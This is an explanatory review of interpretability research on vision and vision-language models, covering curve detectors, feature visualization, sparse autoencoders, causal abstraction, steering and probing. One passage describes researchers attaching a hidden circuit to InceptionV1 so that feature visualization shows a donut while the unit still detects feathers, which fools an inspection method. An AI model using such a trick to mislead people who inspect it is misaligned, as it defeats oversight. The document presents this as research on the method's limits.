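The drawings also showed that barely perceptible changes in a curve's orientation or radius could change the response by several standard deviations. The team called the detectors fragile and expected that changes to individual pixels could exploit them further. If the content of 3b:379 is "a curve at this angle", then a sharp drop in its response to a curve that has hardly changed is a mistake. Defining the content to match the unit's exact responses would avoid this conclusion, but it would make the content trivial.

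The purity claim is also not fully settled, because the units respond to short lines that stick out at right angles to the curve, like the teeth of a comb. The team considered several explanations, including the spokes of wheels, a role in detecting fur, and a side effect of how the network suppresses parallel lines, but could not choose between them. This response need not be part of what the units represent if it is a side effect, but "curve" may be an incomplete label if the units help to detect fur.

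In a follow-up, *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested whether they understood how the network computes these responses. They traced how it combines edges into lines, and then lines and smaller curves into larger curves. At each step, a unit has positive weights from earlier units that match segments along its own curve. One of the researchers then built a network by setting about 50,000 weights by hand, without copying InceptionV1's, and its responses to drawn curves approximated the original ones across a range of radii and angles. It worked less well with varied colours and textures, so it explains the original units' sensitivity to shape better than their generality across colours and textures.

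### Can feature visualization mislead?

The case for causality relied heavily on feature visualization, and Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) give three reasons to distrust it in *Don't trust your eyes*. They first showed that someone with access to a network can fool the method. They attached a small circuit to a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to feathers. The circuit uses a classifier to distinguish photographs from the artificial images generated by feature visualization. It passes on the feather signal for photographs and the signal from a donut unit otherwise. The visualization then shows a donut, although the unit still responds to feathers in photographs. Altering the whole final layer this way reduced the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

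An ordinary network is unlikely to contain such a circuit, so they also tested an unaltered InceptionV1. Each unit in its final layer stands for a known category, such as airplanes. In the earlier layers, they compared the activations produced by the airplane visualization with those produced by photographs of airplanes. On their scale, 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same category, and 0 means as similar as photographs of different categories. The score stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. The visualization therefore activated the airplane unit largely by a different route than photographs of airplanes do.

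The remaining reason is mathematical. Feature visualization looks for the image that gives the highest activation, but the extremes of an unknown function reveal little about its other values. Suppose a unit's activation ranges from 0 to 10. If we guess 5 for every new image, we will never be off by more than 5. Geirhos and colleagues prove that knowing which images produce the 0 and the 10 cannot guarantee a smaller maximum error, even if we also know that the function is a neural network. Nor does it guarantee that we can tell whether a new image's activation is closer to 0 or to 10.

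These results weaken the case for the curve detectors less than they weaken claims that rest on visualizations alone. The test of routes used units in the final layer, and the proof applies to someone who knows only a unit's extremes, whereas Cammarata and colleagues also measured responses to hundreds of photographs and a dense range of drawings. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization to suggest hypotheses but not to confirm them. The best evidence that curves cause the units to respond therefore comes from the drawings, which contain no clocks or wheels that could cause the response instead.

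Dataset examples have their own biases. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that if a researcher collects images above some activation threshold, many of them will be only just above it. A small change in the threshold can replace many of the examples and suggest a different label. Their alternative is to generate images with probabilities

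q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(βs(x))

where p(x) is the probability of x as a natural image, s(x) is the feature's activation and β controls how strongly to favour high activations. An image generator supplies p(x), which keeps the results realistic. In a two-dimensional simulation with the same average activation, this stayed closer to the original distribution than a threshold did, at a distance of 0.51 compared with 0.62, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. They also applied the method to features in DINOv3, a recent vision transformer. Realistic images have a cost, however, because they bring back the things that normally accompany a feature. A curve unit would presumably yield clocks again.

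### From separate detectors to one code for orientation

The ten curve units left gaps between some of their preferred angles. Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on the early layers of InceptionV1 and found curve features that matched the known units, along with others that filled several of the gaps. The network carried information about these missing angles in combinations of units. The autoencoder also split a unit that responds to curves at two very different orientations, mainly into two features that each respond to one orientation and a third that responds to both. The third feature weakened as Gorton increased the penalty on activity, so it may be an artefact of the method. This also means that the number of detectors researchers find depends partly on their settings. Gorton presents these results as examples, not as a systematic survey.

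*Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) treated rotated detectors as a family from the start. Its method learns features from activations for 32 rotated and mirrored versions of each image, so it records how each feature changes as the image turns. Curve features matched themselves only after a 360-degree turn, while a line feature did so after 180 degrees.

Curve detectors also occur in vision transformers. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes some found with sparse autoencoders in the second layer of a transformer trained to classify images. Each feature responded to curves at a particular angle, and together they covered all angles. This is evidence that the transformer has similar detectors, but not that it computes them in the same way. Some features in early layers also depended on how the transformer divides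 the image into patches. A detector for L-shaped corners responded when a corner lined up with the patch grid, but not when the same corner was split across several patches.

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, a team that includes Cammarata, argue that the separate curve detectors are fragments of one continuous code. Their *block-sparse featurizer* resembles a sparse autoencoder but groups the directions into blocks:

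x ≈ z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + …

Here x is a vector of activations, each D is a block of several directions, and each z is a list of numbers, one for each direction in the block. Only a few blocks can be active at once, but the numbers within an active block can vary freely. The size of z measures how strongly a concept is present, and the pattern of its numbers shows which variety of the concept it is. In InceptionV1, a single block was active for curves at every orientation.

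To see how the block encodes orientation, the researchers drew curves at every angle θ and recorded the block's contribution, m(θ). A full turn brings m(θ) back to where it started, so they could write it as a constant plus a sum of waves:

m(θ) = m₀ + Σ (aₖ cos kθ + bₖ sin kθ)

The k = 1 wave repeats every 360 degrees and accounted for 59% of the variation. The k = 2 wave repeats every 180 degrees and accounted for 18%, and the k = 3 wave repeats every 120 degrees and accounted for 12%. Fel and colleagues think the k = 2 wave explains an earlier finding that some families of curve units respond again after a 180-degree turn.

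A simple calculation shows how separate detectors can arise from such a code. Suppose a unit uses only the first wave, computing cos(θ − θ₀) − 0.8 and setting negative values to zero. It will be active only for curves within about 37 degrees of θ₀. Ten units with evenly spaced values of θ₀ would look like a family of ten detectors, although they would all be computed from the same two numbers.

The evidence that the block is a better description than the ten units is indirect. On artificial data with a known structure, the block methods recovered between 93% and 97% of the variation in each factor, compared with about 53% for a standard sparse autoencoder. They also described DINOv3's activations in fewer bits. However, the researchers built the artificial data to fit the assumption behind their method, and neither result concerns the curve layer of InceptionV1. Hu and colleagues cite independent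 evidence that sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting points can find different features within the same subspaces, which suggests that the subspace is a more stable object of study than the individual features. The two descriptions are still compatible, because researchers at Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the block method, found that a group of ordinary sparse-autoencoder features can jointly reconstruct a curved structure that no single feature covers.

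### Does the content survive the change of vehicle?

On the older account, activity in 3b:379 means that there is a curve at the unit's preferred angle. The newer account still allows the model to represent a curve at that angle, but the state of the whole block gives the angle, and the activity of 3b:379 is a partial measurement of that state.

What counts as a mistake depends on whether researchers treat a single unit or a group of units as the representation. Suppose an image contains a curve at 20 degrees, and two units tuned to 0 and 40 degrees are each half active. If each unit represents a curve at its preferred angle, both are somewhat wrong, but if the pattern across them represents a single angle, it can be exactly right. Researchers can also use the group to distinguish responding when there is no curve from getting the angle of a real curve wrong, which they can't do with a single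 unit.

A defender of the older account could give each unit a broader content, such as "a curve within 40 degrees of this angle". Both units would then be correct, but neither would represent 20 degrees. The network has enough information to compute that angle, but whether it does depends on the later layers. If they combine the units so that small differences in angle affect the result, the block as a whole represents the precise angle. If they respond only to the second wave, they respond identically to a curve and to the same curve after half a turn, so "orientation" would be a better label than "curve at this angle". Drawings and tuning curves can't distinguish these possibilities, because they show what the block responds to and not how the network uses it.

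### Selective units that a network can do without

Real units, like the invented cat unit, can respond selectively and still matter little to the network. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that a unit's selectivity for a category was a poor predictor of its importance for the task. They also found that networks that performed well on new images relied less on individual units. A common measure of selectivity compares a unit's average activation for images in category A, μ(A), with its average for all other images, μ(not A):

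selectivity = (μ(A) − μ(not A)) / (μ(A) + μ(not A))

It equals 0 when the averages are the same and 1 when only the chosen category activates the unit.

A unit can have a high selectivity score for an object and still respond to many images without it. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) examined 15 units in GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1) that earlier researchers had labeled as bus detectors. One had an average activation of 109.4 for buses and 17.6 for everything else, for a selectivity of 0.72. It was active for every bus image, but also for 72.6% of the images without a bus. Weighting responses by their size, as Cammarata and colleagues did, makes the label look more reasonable, because the unit's average response to buses was about six times its average response to everything else. But the unit separates buses from other things only if later parts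 of the network treat strong and weak responses differently.

The finding about importance depends on the measure used. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) confirmed that deleting one unit hardly changes a network's overall accuracy, but found that it can seriously reduce accuracy on particular categories. With 1,000 equally common categories, a deletion that lowers accuracy on one category from 80% to 30% lowers overall accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) explains that the two studies tested different proxies for importance, so their results need not conflict.

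Back-up units can also hide a unit's importance, as they could for the cat unit. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) mentions an analysis in which deleting units cumulatively, instead of one at a time, made selectivity look beneficial. In the language model studied in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026), removing one readable unit changed the predictions by less than 0.001 nats, a tiny amount, because many units carried the same feature. The paper recommends removing the direction they share instead. The curve units may be similar. If ten of them measure the same position in a block, deleting one might have little effect even if the network relies heavily on orientation. A null result would then be evidence against the single unit as the vehicle, but not against the content.

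Experiments on groups of units support this reading. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle, in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, found that deleting units selective for faces, bodies, scenes or words impaired a network's recognition in different ways. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) reports that suppressing the most face-selective 10% of units in a multimodal model's image encoder impaired its recognition of faces, while activating such units biased the model towards perceiving faces whatever the input. These units therefore have a role in recognising faces, but it may not be the same role that face-selective areas have in the brain. Dipani and Murty, in *Category-selectivity in ANNs differs systematically from human fMRI responses*, used a standard brain-imaging test to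 identify category-selective units in 35 networks and found systematic differences from the human visual cortex.

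## How can interventions show that content is used?

Deleting a component shows whether a network depends on it, but not what the network uses it for. If a network recognises fewer cups after a researcher deletes its curve features, the later layers may have needed information about the angle of the rim, or they may work badly whenever part of their usual input is missing. Researchers can learn more by replacing a component's activity with its activity for another image. If the component carries the content they think it does, they can predict which new answer the network will give.

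### Swapping activity between two images

This kind of replacement is called an *interchange intervention* and uses two inputs, a *base* and a *source*. Suppose the base is the photograph of a cat on a red chair, and the source shows the same cat on a blue chair. A researcher suspects that certain directions in the image encoder carry the chair's colour. They run the model on the source and record the activations along those directions. They then run it on the base, replace the activations along the same directions with the recorded ones, and let the remaining layers run as usual. If the suspicion is right, the model should now answer that the chair is blue and still identify the animal as a cat.

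Researchers can intervene at any point between the pixels and the answer. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes swaps inside the image encoder, at the positions of dots in a picture. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes swaps in the language model, at the last position of the prompt.

### A network small enough to check by hand

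To predict the result of a swap, a researcher needs a hypothesis about the steps of the computation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, by Harding, Atticus Geiger and Thomas Icard, uses a task that psychologists give to children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether both pairs show the same relation. They do if the objects match within both pairs (two diamonds, two smiling faces) or differ within both pairs (a diamond and a square, a smile and a frown). They don't if only one pair matches (two diamonds, a smile and a frown). Humans and chimpanzees can succeed at this task, but pigeons have not, and some researchers doubted that neural networks could learn it in a general way.

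The obvious method is to decide whether pair one matches, decide whether pair two matches, and check whether the two verdicts agree. This is the simple causal model. The paper also gives a small network, built by hand, that solves the task. Each object enters the network as a number, 0 or 1. Two units handle each pair. For objects x₁ and x₂, one unit computes x₁ − x₂ and the other x₂ − x₁, and both set negative results to zero. Their sum is therefore the size of the difference within pair one, which we can call a. The other two units do the same for pair two, giving b. After one more layer, the network computes

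y = |a − b| − 0.99(a + b)

and sets y to zero if it is negative. Zero means "same relation" and anything above zero means "different". The weight is 0.99 because a weight of 1 would give exactly zero when one pair matches and the other differs, and the network would answer "same relation".

Suppose both pairs in the base match. Then a, b and y are all 0, and the answer is "same". In the source, pair two differs. The researcher copies the two units for pair two from the source into the base, which changes b to 1. Now y = 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, and the answer is "different". The simple model predicts this, because changing its verdict on pair two from "match" to "differ" makes the two verdicts disagree. It also correctly predicts the results of the other possible changes to pair two.

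| Base | Copied in | y before setting negatives to zero | Network's answer | Simple model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0, b = 0 | b = 1 | 0.01 | different | different |
| a = 1, b = 1 | b = 0 | 0.01 | different | different |
| a = 1, b = 0 | b = 1 | −1.98 | same | same |
| a = 0, b = 1 | b = 0 | 0 | same | same |

The swaps also help to identify the vehicle, the part of the network that carries the content. Suppose the researcher thinks the first unit for pair two carries the verdict alone. If the source's second pair is 0 and 1, that unit computes 0 − 1 and outputs zero, while its partner outputs 1. Copying only the first unit into a base with two matching pairs changes nothing, although the simple model predicts "different". The verdict on pair two depends on both units together.

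A simple model is a *causal abstraction* of a network if a researcher can match its variables to separate parts of the network so that interventions on the network have the effects the model predicts. The match must include a rule for translating the states of each part into values of its variable. The researcher may ignore parts that match no variable, such as the extra layer before the output here. Trained networks rarely fit perfectly, so researchers usually report *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the simple model predicts.

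### Information, use and error in the small network

The units for pair two meet Harding's Information criterion, since they indicate whether the objects match. The swaps provide better evidence of Use than a deletion would. Setting both units to zero doesn't remove the information about pair two, because zero normally means "match". If pair two already matched, the deletion would change nothing, and a researcher who tested only such cases would conclude that the network ignores these units.

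In the paper's example of Misrepresentation, a researcher sets the verdict on two smiling faces to "differ", which makes both the verdict and the final answer wrong. With inputs of only 0 and 1, the network never misrepresents a pair without intervention, but it can if we allow values in between. Let pair one be 0 and 1, and pair two 0.500 and 0.504. Both pairs differ, so the right answer is "same relation". But a is 1 and b is 0.004, so y = 0.996 − 0.99 × 1.004 ≈ 0.002, and the network answers "different", as if pair two matched.

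The units for pair two may misrepresent a slight difference as a match, but the error could also lie in the later layers. If pair one matches exactly, the same state gives y = 0.004 − 0.99 × 0.004 = 0.00004, which is above zero, and the network correctly treats pair two as differing. So the units could be right both times, with the later layers misusing them in the first case, much as the arm misuses good information when someone wears prism glasses.

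Algebra shows that the network answers "different" exactly when one difference is more than 199 times the other. If that is what it computes, it makes no mistakes, even about the slightly different pair. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* concludes that we can find errors in such intermediate states only if we sometimes prefer a simple model that fits the network imperfectly to a complicated one that fits it exactly. The paper suggests two reasons for doing so, neither of which comes from the swaps themselves. Simpler models may predict behaviour better in new cases, and a larger system may treat the odd answer as an error and correct it.

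### What do the inputs stand for?

The paper assumes that the four inputs already represent shapes and facial expressions and that the output already represents yes or no. It addresses only how the states in between acquire content, and explicitly leaves aside how the inputs and output acquire theirs.

In vision, much of the dispute is about that. Suppose the four numbers are shades of grey in a photograph. If the last two numbers represent the brightness of two regions of the image, the units for pair two represent whether those regions are equally bright, but if those numbers represent the paint on two walls, the units represent whether the walls have the same paint. A shadow on one wall would distinguish these readings, as it did for the chair. But every swap in the table has the same result under both readings, so more swaps would not help us choose between them.

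Interchange interventions therefore support the conditional claim that, if the inputs represent a certain property, the units for pair two represent whether two things share it. They still rule out some contents for those units, such as a verdict on pair one or on the whole display. A multimodal model's verbal answers don't settle which property the inputs represent, even though the words have public meanings, because "same" can describe equal brightness as well as identical paint.

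### How freely may a researcher redescribe the network?

In the small network, each variable matches its own set of units, but trained networks are usually less neatly organized. Geiger and other colleagues trained a network on the two-pairs task and couldn't find the simple model by matching variables to sets of units, but found it after rotating the activations.

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) gives a small example of how rotation helps. Two units store two yes-or-no values on axes tilted by 20 degrees, so the values (1, 0) become activations of about (0.94, −0.34), and (1, 1) becomes (1.28, 0.60). The output should be 1 only when both values are 1. Suppose a researcher wants to transfer the second value from a source input with values (1, 1) to a base input with values (1, 0). Copying the second unit gives (0.94, 0.60), which matches no pair of yes-or-no values, and the output stays at 0.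 The researcher has to rotate both sets of activations back by 20 degrees, replace the base's second value with the source's, and rotate the result forward again. This gives (1.28, 0.60), and the output becomes 1. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes the same three steps for language models, where a training procedure finds the rotation.

Some redescriptions are harder to accept than rotation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* considers a circuit with two internal variables. One records whether pair one matches, but nothing later depends on it. The other is computed from all four objects and holds the final answer. Nothing in the circuit records whether pair two matches, but a researcher can define a new variable, "the two internal variables agree", which has the value "yes" exactly when pair two matches. Intervening on this variable requires replacing functions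 inside the circuit, not just overwriting a number. According to the paper, the circuit implements the simple model in a minimal sense, though we might not want to explain an agent's success this way. The paper attributes this reluctance to our standards for good explanations.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the test becomes trivial if redescriptions are unlimited. They assume that a network solves its task, that different inputs always produce different activations at every layer, that each layer could produce every possible output, and that the network is large enough for the steps of the proposed model to fit in order. Then, for any model that solves the task, some redescription makes that model an abstraction of the network. Roughly, if every photograph produces a different vector, the vector identifies the photograph, so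 a complicated enough redescription can work like a lookup table, giving each vector whatever values the researcher's model requires.

Their experiments show that this problem also arises in practice. On the two-pairs task, they found the simple model with over 80% interchange accuracy in a network with random weights, which had learned nothing. They also tested language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a model should continue with "Juana". Flexible redescriptions reached 100% accuracy on models with random weights. In such cases the accuracy must come from the redescription, which the researchers had trained to pass the test.

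The main argument for allowing only linear redescriptions, such as rotations, is that later layers can easily read linearly encoded information. A layer typically starts by taking weighted sums of its inputs, so it can pick out a direction in one step, whereas a tangled code might take several layers to decode. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, linear redescriptions also followed the language model's learning more closely, approaching perfect accuracy only once the model was fully trained. The team found this suggestive but couldn't justify it formally. Linear redescriptions sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so they may have learned part of the task themselves.

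A linear redescription can use several directions at once. For example, the circular code for the angle of curves lies mostly in a few planes, and a researcher could swap a whole plane. But allowing only linear redescriptions could still miss some codes. Researchers found that small networks trained to repeat sequences use a vector's direction to store a symbol and its length to store the symbol's place in the sequence, and no rotation can separate the two. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no comparable case in a large pretrained language model.

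A redescription of a network should also work on new kinds of input. In the same way, if a child solves the two-pairs task with shapes and faces by the obvious method, and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we should expect the child to solve it with arrows. Sutter and colleagues' flexible redescriptions worked on new examples of the same kind, even in untrained networks, but failed when the test sentences contained names that were absent from training. So for vision, testing on more pictures of the same objects is not enough.

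### What different experiments allow researchers to claim

Even a well-chosen swap supports only some of the claims that researchers make about a component. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort such claims using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between associations, the effects of interventions, and counterfactuals about single cases. For a component that may represent cats, the three kinds of claim are as follows.

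| Question | Supported claim | Claim that needs more evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Does its activity go with cats? | A probe can read "cat" from it | The model uses it to recognise cats |
| Does changing it change the answers? | Changing it affects answers, on average, for the pictures tested | It is the only mechanism, or it works the same way in new pictures |
| Would changing it have changed the answer to *this* photograph? | It made the difference in this case | It makes the difference in other photographs |

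To answer the last question, a researcher can run the same photograph again with the component changed. The difficulty is deciding what else to hold fixed. If the network has back-up units, for instance, the network's answer may change only when the researcher holds those units at their original values. Joshi and colleagues conclude that a successful swap shows that a component is sufficient to shift the output. It doesn't show that the component is necessary or that no other pathway would have the same effect.

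They treat steering, in which a researcher adds a vector to the activations to push the output in some direction, as even weaker evidence about content. Steering gives the researcher a "control handle", but the vector may mix several concepts or change the output by a route the model never normally takes. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, they judged that about half could be read as stronger than the method supported.

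### Shape, colour and sameness in vision transformers

The two-pairs task also exists for image models. In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) made images of objects in 16 shapes and 16 colours. They trained vision transformers either to judge whether two objects were the same or to compare two pairs. Models that started from the CLIP and DINOv2 encoders reached at least 97% accuracy on new images.

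To find out how a CLIP model judges whether two objects are the same, researchers searched for linear subspaces that carried shape or colour and tested them with swaps. In one test, the image contained two objects of the same shape but different colours. Copying the matching colour into the model's representation of one object should change the answer from "different" to "same". This worked in the first few layers, and swapping one property left the other intact. From layer 5 onwards, swaps at the objects' positions succeeded no more often than chance.

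The researchers then looked for the intermediate verdict in the two-pairs task. They trained a linear probe to tell whether a pair matched, then added the directions it had learned to the model's activations. At layer 5, adding the "different" direction to a matching pair reliably made the model treat it as a differing pair. Adding the direction for the relation the pair already had had little effect, so the change did not come from disturbing the activations in general. In deeper layers, the probe remained accurate but the intervention stopped working. The deeper activations at the pair's positions still carried the verdict, but the model apparently no longer relied on them.

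One possible reason is that the computation had moved to the background patches, which the model relied on almost entirely for the objects' positions after layer 6. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found something similar in multimodal models that had to use the order of coloured squares in a picture. Swapping the squares' visual tokens did not reliably change the answer, but swapping them together with the tokens for the surrounding strips of background did. These models may therefore represent an object's position partly outside the patches that show the object.

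Lepori and colleagues also tested how widely the model's same-or-different judgement applied by inserting colours and shapes that the model had never seen. Vectors made by adding the codes of two real objects usually worked, averages of two codes worked somewhat less well, and random vectors failed completely. The content of the model's comparison is therefore better described as "these two are the same in shape or colour, within a certain range" than as "these two are the same", which is too broad.

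These experiments meet many of the conditions for a strong claim about use. The researchers had a definite hypothesis, restricted themselves to linear redescriptions and ran a control. But the pictures were simple, with each object lined up with the patch grid, and the researchers had trained the models for these tasks. It is less clear how far the results apply to a multimodal model describing an ordinary photograph.

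### Steering multimodal models

Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, worked with more realistic pictures and six models from the Qwen, Gemma and LLaVA families. For each concept, they took 100 pairs of images, one with the concept and one without. For objects, the second image was often an edited copy of the first with the object removed. They averaged the difference in activations at a layer to get a vector for the concept:

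v = (1/N) Σ (h(x⁺) − h(x⁻))

Here N is the number of pairs, x⁺ is the image with the concept, x⁻ is the image without it, and h is the activation vector. They then added v to the model's activations while it described other images, and used GPT-4o to judge whether the concept appeared in each description.

At each model's best layer, the average success rate was 75% for emotions, 59% for objects, 26% for visual styles and 25% for abstract concepts such as justice. The team also compared how much the score for the concept's name as the next word changed when they added the vector to an image without the concept and when the concept was really there. The ratio of the two changes ranged from 0.78 to 0.98, where 1 would mean that the vector had the same effect as the concept itself.

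This is good evidence that the vectors control what the models write, but weaker evidence that they represent visual content. The vectors come from the language model's activations at the last position of the prompt, just before the answer begins. By then, the model may already be preparing to write "cat". A vector that encoded "write the word 'cat'" could also steer the description and score close to 1.

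Subtracting a vector made the models mention the object less often, so their descriptions depended on something the vector captured. Yet the score for the object's name rose by a factor of a million or more in the deeper layers. Deng and colleagues suggest that the model compensates by relying more on the image, which still shows the object, but they acknowledge that they inferred this from behaviour and that it needs other evidence.

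Their geometry experiment shows why a claim about use should specify the task. They compared diagrams with and without helpful extra lines and added the resulting vector while models solved problems. The vector made words such as "parallel" more likely, but not words such as "connect" and "extend", which describe drawing a line. Accuracy barely improved, rising by 1.6% for the best model. By Harding's standard, the models may use this information to describe a diagram without using it to solve the problem.

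### Tracing a path from picture to answer

Steering changes one vector but doesn't explain the steps between that change and the model's output. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tried to map those steps in the language model of Gemma 3 4B. It used *transcoders*, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to imitate what one part of each layer computes, with only 48 features active at a time. Researchers can replace those parts with transcoders and trace how one feature influences another in the resulting model.

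For a given picture and prompt, researchers held the attention weights and other non-linear steps fixed, which let them divide each feature's value among the earlier features that feed it, as Cammarata's team did for the curve detectors. An *attribution graph* maps all the large contributions. People then inspect the images that activate each feature and group similar features by hand.

In one test, the team gave the model a picture of Mars and the words "This is the planet". They suppressed the features for the appearance of Mars in the middle layers and activated those they had found for the Earth. As predicted, the later features and the answer changed to ones related to the Earth. This is close to an interchange intervention. However, the team judged such results by inspection and did not report a success rate. They also ran the tests on the version with transcoders, which only approximates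 the original model.

The picture of Mars also activated features for space shuttles, although it showed none. If these features represent "there is a space shuttle here", they were wrong. Yang and colleagues instead interpret them as associations, as when a person sees a planet and thinks of rockets, in which case the features were not wrong. A researcher could decide between these readings by testing whether activating the features makes the model report a shuttle in the picture or merely mention one.

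The team also studied a mistake in which the model was shown a hand with six fingers and answered that there were five. The graph contained a path from the image, through features for the appearance of a hand and the number five, to the answer. The researchers found no feature for six, and the score for "6" was no higher than for unrelated digits. In other pictures, they found features that responded to groups of three objects, so the model can represent number visually to some extent. They suspect that the image encoder did not convey the extra finger clearly, but they could not rule out that the language model received the information and did not use it.

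## Does the language model use what the image encoder carries?

The mistake about the six-fingered hand could have arisen in the image encoder or in the language model. Researchers who try to find out which is responsible for such mistakes often find evidence that it is the language model. A probe can recover the right answer from the model's activity even when the model gives a wrong one.

### Three-legged ostriches and blue bananas

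*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* tests this with pairs of pictures, one normal and one edited. For example, a model is asked how many legs an ostrich has in an ordinary picture and in one edited to give it three legs. Across 197 pairs, the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered correctly for 138 of the normal pictures but only 6 of the edited ones. In 131 of the 138 pairs where it got the normal picture right, it gave the same answer for the edited one.

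The researchers trained a separate probe for each of the language model's 36 layers to predict a count from one to nine at the last position of the prompt, just before the model answers. They trained the probes on ordinary photographs whose objects the model had counted correctly, so the probes could not have memorised the edited animals. In 49.8% of the cases where the model gave the familiar count for an edited picture, a reliable probe in a middle layer had already predicted the true count. The figure was 62.5% for the larger Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

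To find out at which layers this information starts to matter, the team measured how far each edit moved the probe towards the true count and how far it moved the model's own scores. An edit that moved the probe one standard deviation further moved the model's scores only 0.12 further in layers 12 to 23, but 0.88 further in the last twelve layers. Two other models also showed a strong link only in later layers.

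The team then copied the last position's activity from the 3B model's run on the edited picture into its run on the normal one. Swaps in early and middle layers had little effect. At layer 27 the average shift towards the edited count jumped from 0.07 to 0.22, almost entirely during the attention step, and it reached 0.30 at the final layer. Some rise is inevitable, because the final state at this position determines the answer. The timing is more informative, since about three quarters of the effect appeared by layer 27 and very little of it before layer 21. But these swaps did not change the activity at the image's own positions, so the language model could still use information from the normal picture of a two-legged ostrich.

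Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, also changed the image positions. They showed ten models objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana. Probes could read the colour from early layers about equally well whether the model went on to answer "blue" or "yellow". In nine of the models, the team copied activity from a run on a yellow banana into the run on the blue one, at a layer between about a third and three quarters of the way through the model. Copying the last position alone switched the answer to "yellow" in at most 1% of cases.

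Copying the states at every position switched the answer in 60% to 84% of cases, but that result is not very informative, because replacing every state at a layer amounts to finishing the run on the yellow banana. Copying only the image positions switched 51% to 84% of answers, while copying only the text positions switched at most 2%. This suggests that the colour information is still mostly at the image positions at that depth, and that later layers use it from there.

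Some failures may still begin in the encoder. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) tested 14 encoders and found that simple probes recovered little information about some three-dimensional properties. The paper notes that the information may be present in a form that its probes, which averaged over all the patches, could not detect.

### Answers that survive blur

To test whether the model uses the picture, a researcher can also remove detail from it and check whether the answer changes. This doesn't require looking inside the model. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* tests three models this way on twelve benchmarks, with seven levels of blur. At the strongest level, nobody could make out the outlines of objects. Yet 32.2% of the answers from Qwen2.5-VL-3B stayed the same at every level, as did 28.7% from the 7B version and 48.1% from LLaVA-7B.

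A model can reasonably keep its answer when a picture is blurred if the picture still shows enough to answer the question, such as whether a scene is a beach or a forest. The answer can also come from general knowledge. Without the picture, the models still answered between 34% and 38% of questions correctly. In one example, a model said that some cows were eating hay, although the correct answer was grains. It gave the same answer at every level of blur, but as the blur increased, its explanation shifted from what it claimed to see towards what cows usually eat.

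On a benchmark that asks whether an object is present, accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8% under the strongest blur, which is evidence that many answers depended on the missing detail. The answers that never changed were 93.3% accurate, but an unchanged answer keeps the score it had on the sharp picture. The 93.3% therefore shows only that these answers were about as accurate as the rest to begin with, not that the benchmark rewards models for ignoring the picture.

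### A gap between two percentages

Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurs only the part of the picture that the question is about. For the question "Is there a spoon in the image?", one program looks for a spoon and another traces its outline. Zhang then measures how much the model's predictions for the next token, or piece of text, change:

VSI = Σ p(t) log [p(t) / p′(t)]

Here p(t) is the probability of token t with the clear picture, and p′(t) is its probability with the blurred one. A score of zero means nothing changed. Across six models and three benchmarks, 40% to 97% of questions scored below 0.05. Blurring the whole picture usually did affect Qwen3-VL-8B, the model Zhang tested most closely, and only 6% of its questions scored below 0.05.

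Zhang trained probes on the output of each model's image encoder to tell clear pictures from blurred versions of them, using 83 pictures on which Qwen3-VL scored below 0.05. The probes were right 72% to 79% of the time, but the models' most likely next token changed for only 2% to 11% of the pictures. Zhang defines the gap as the first figure minus the second, which for Qwen3-VL is 0.734 − 0.024 = 0.710.

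This subtraction overstates the gap because a probe that guesses is right half the time. If the encoder carried no information about the blur and the model never changed its answer, the gap would still be 0.5. When we rescale the probe's accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1, the probe on Qwen3-VL's encoder scores 0.468 and the gap falls to 0.444. Across the six models, the rescaled gap is between 0.38 and 0.47.

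Zhang selected the 83 pictures because Qwen3-VL's predictions barely changed on them, which partly explains that model's low rate of change. The other five models provide better evidence because Zhang did not select the pictures based on their predictions, and they still changed only 6% to 11% of their answers. On a comparison set where Qwen3-VL did react, the probes reached 86% to 91%. The blur was therefore easier to detect in that set, and it may have been slighter in the original 83.

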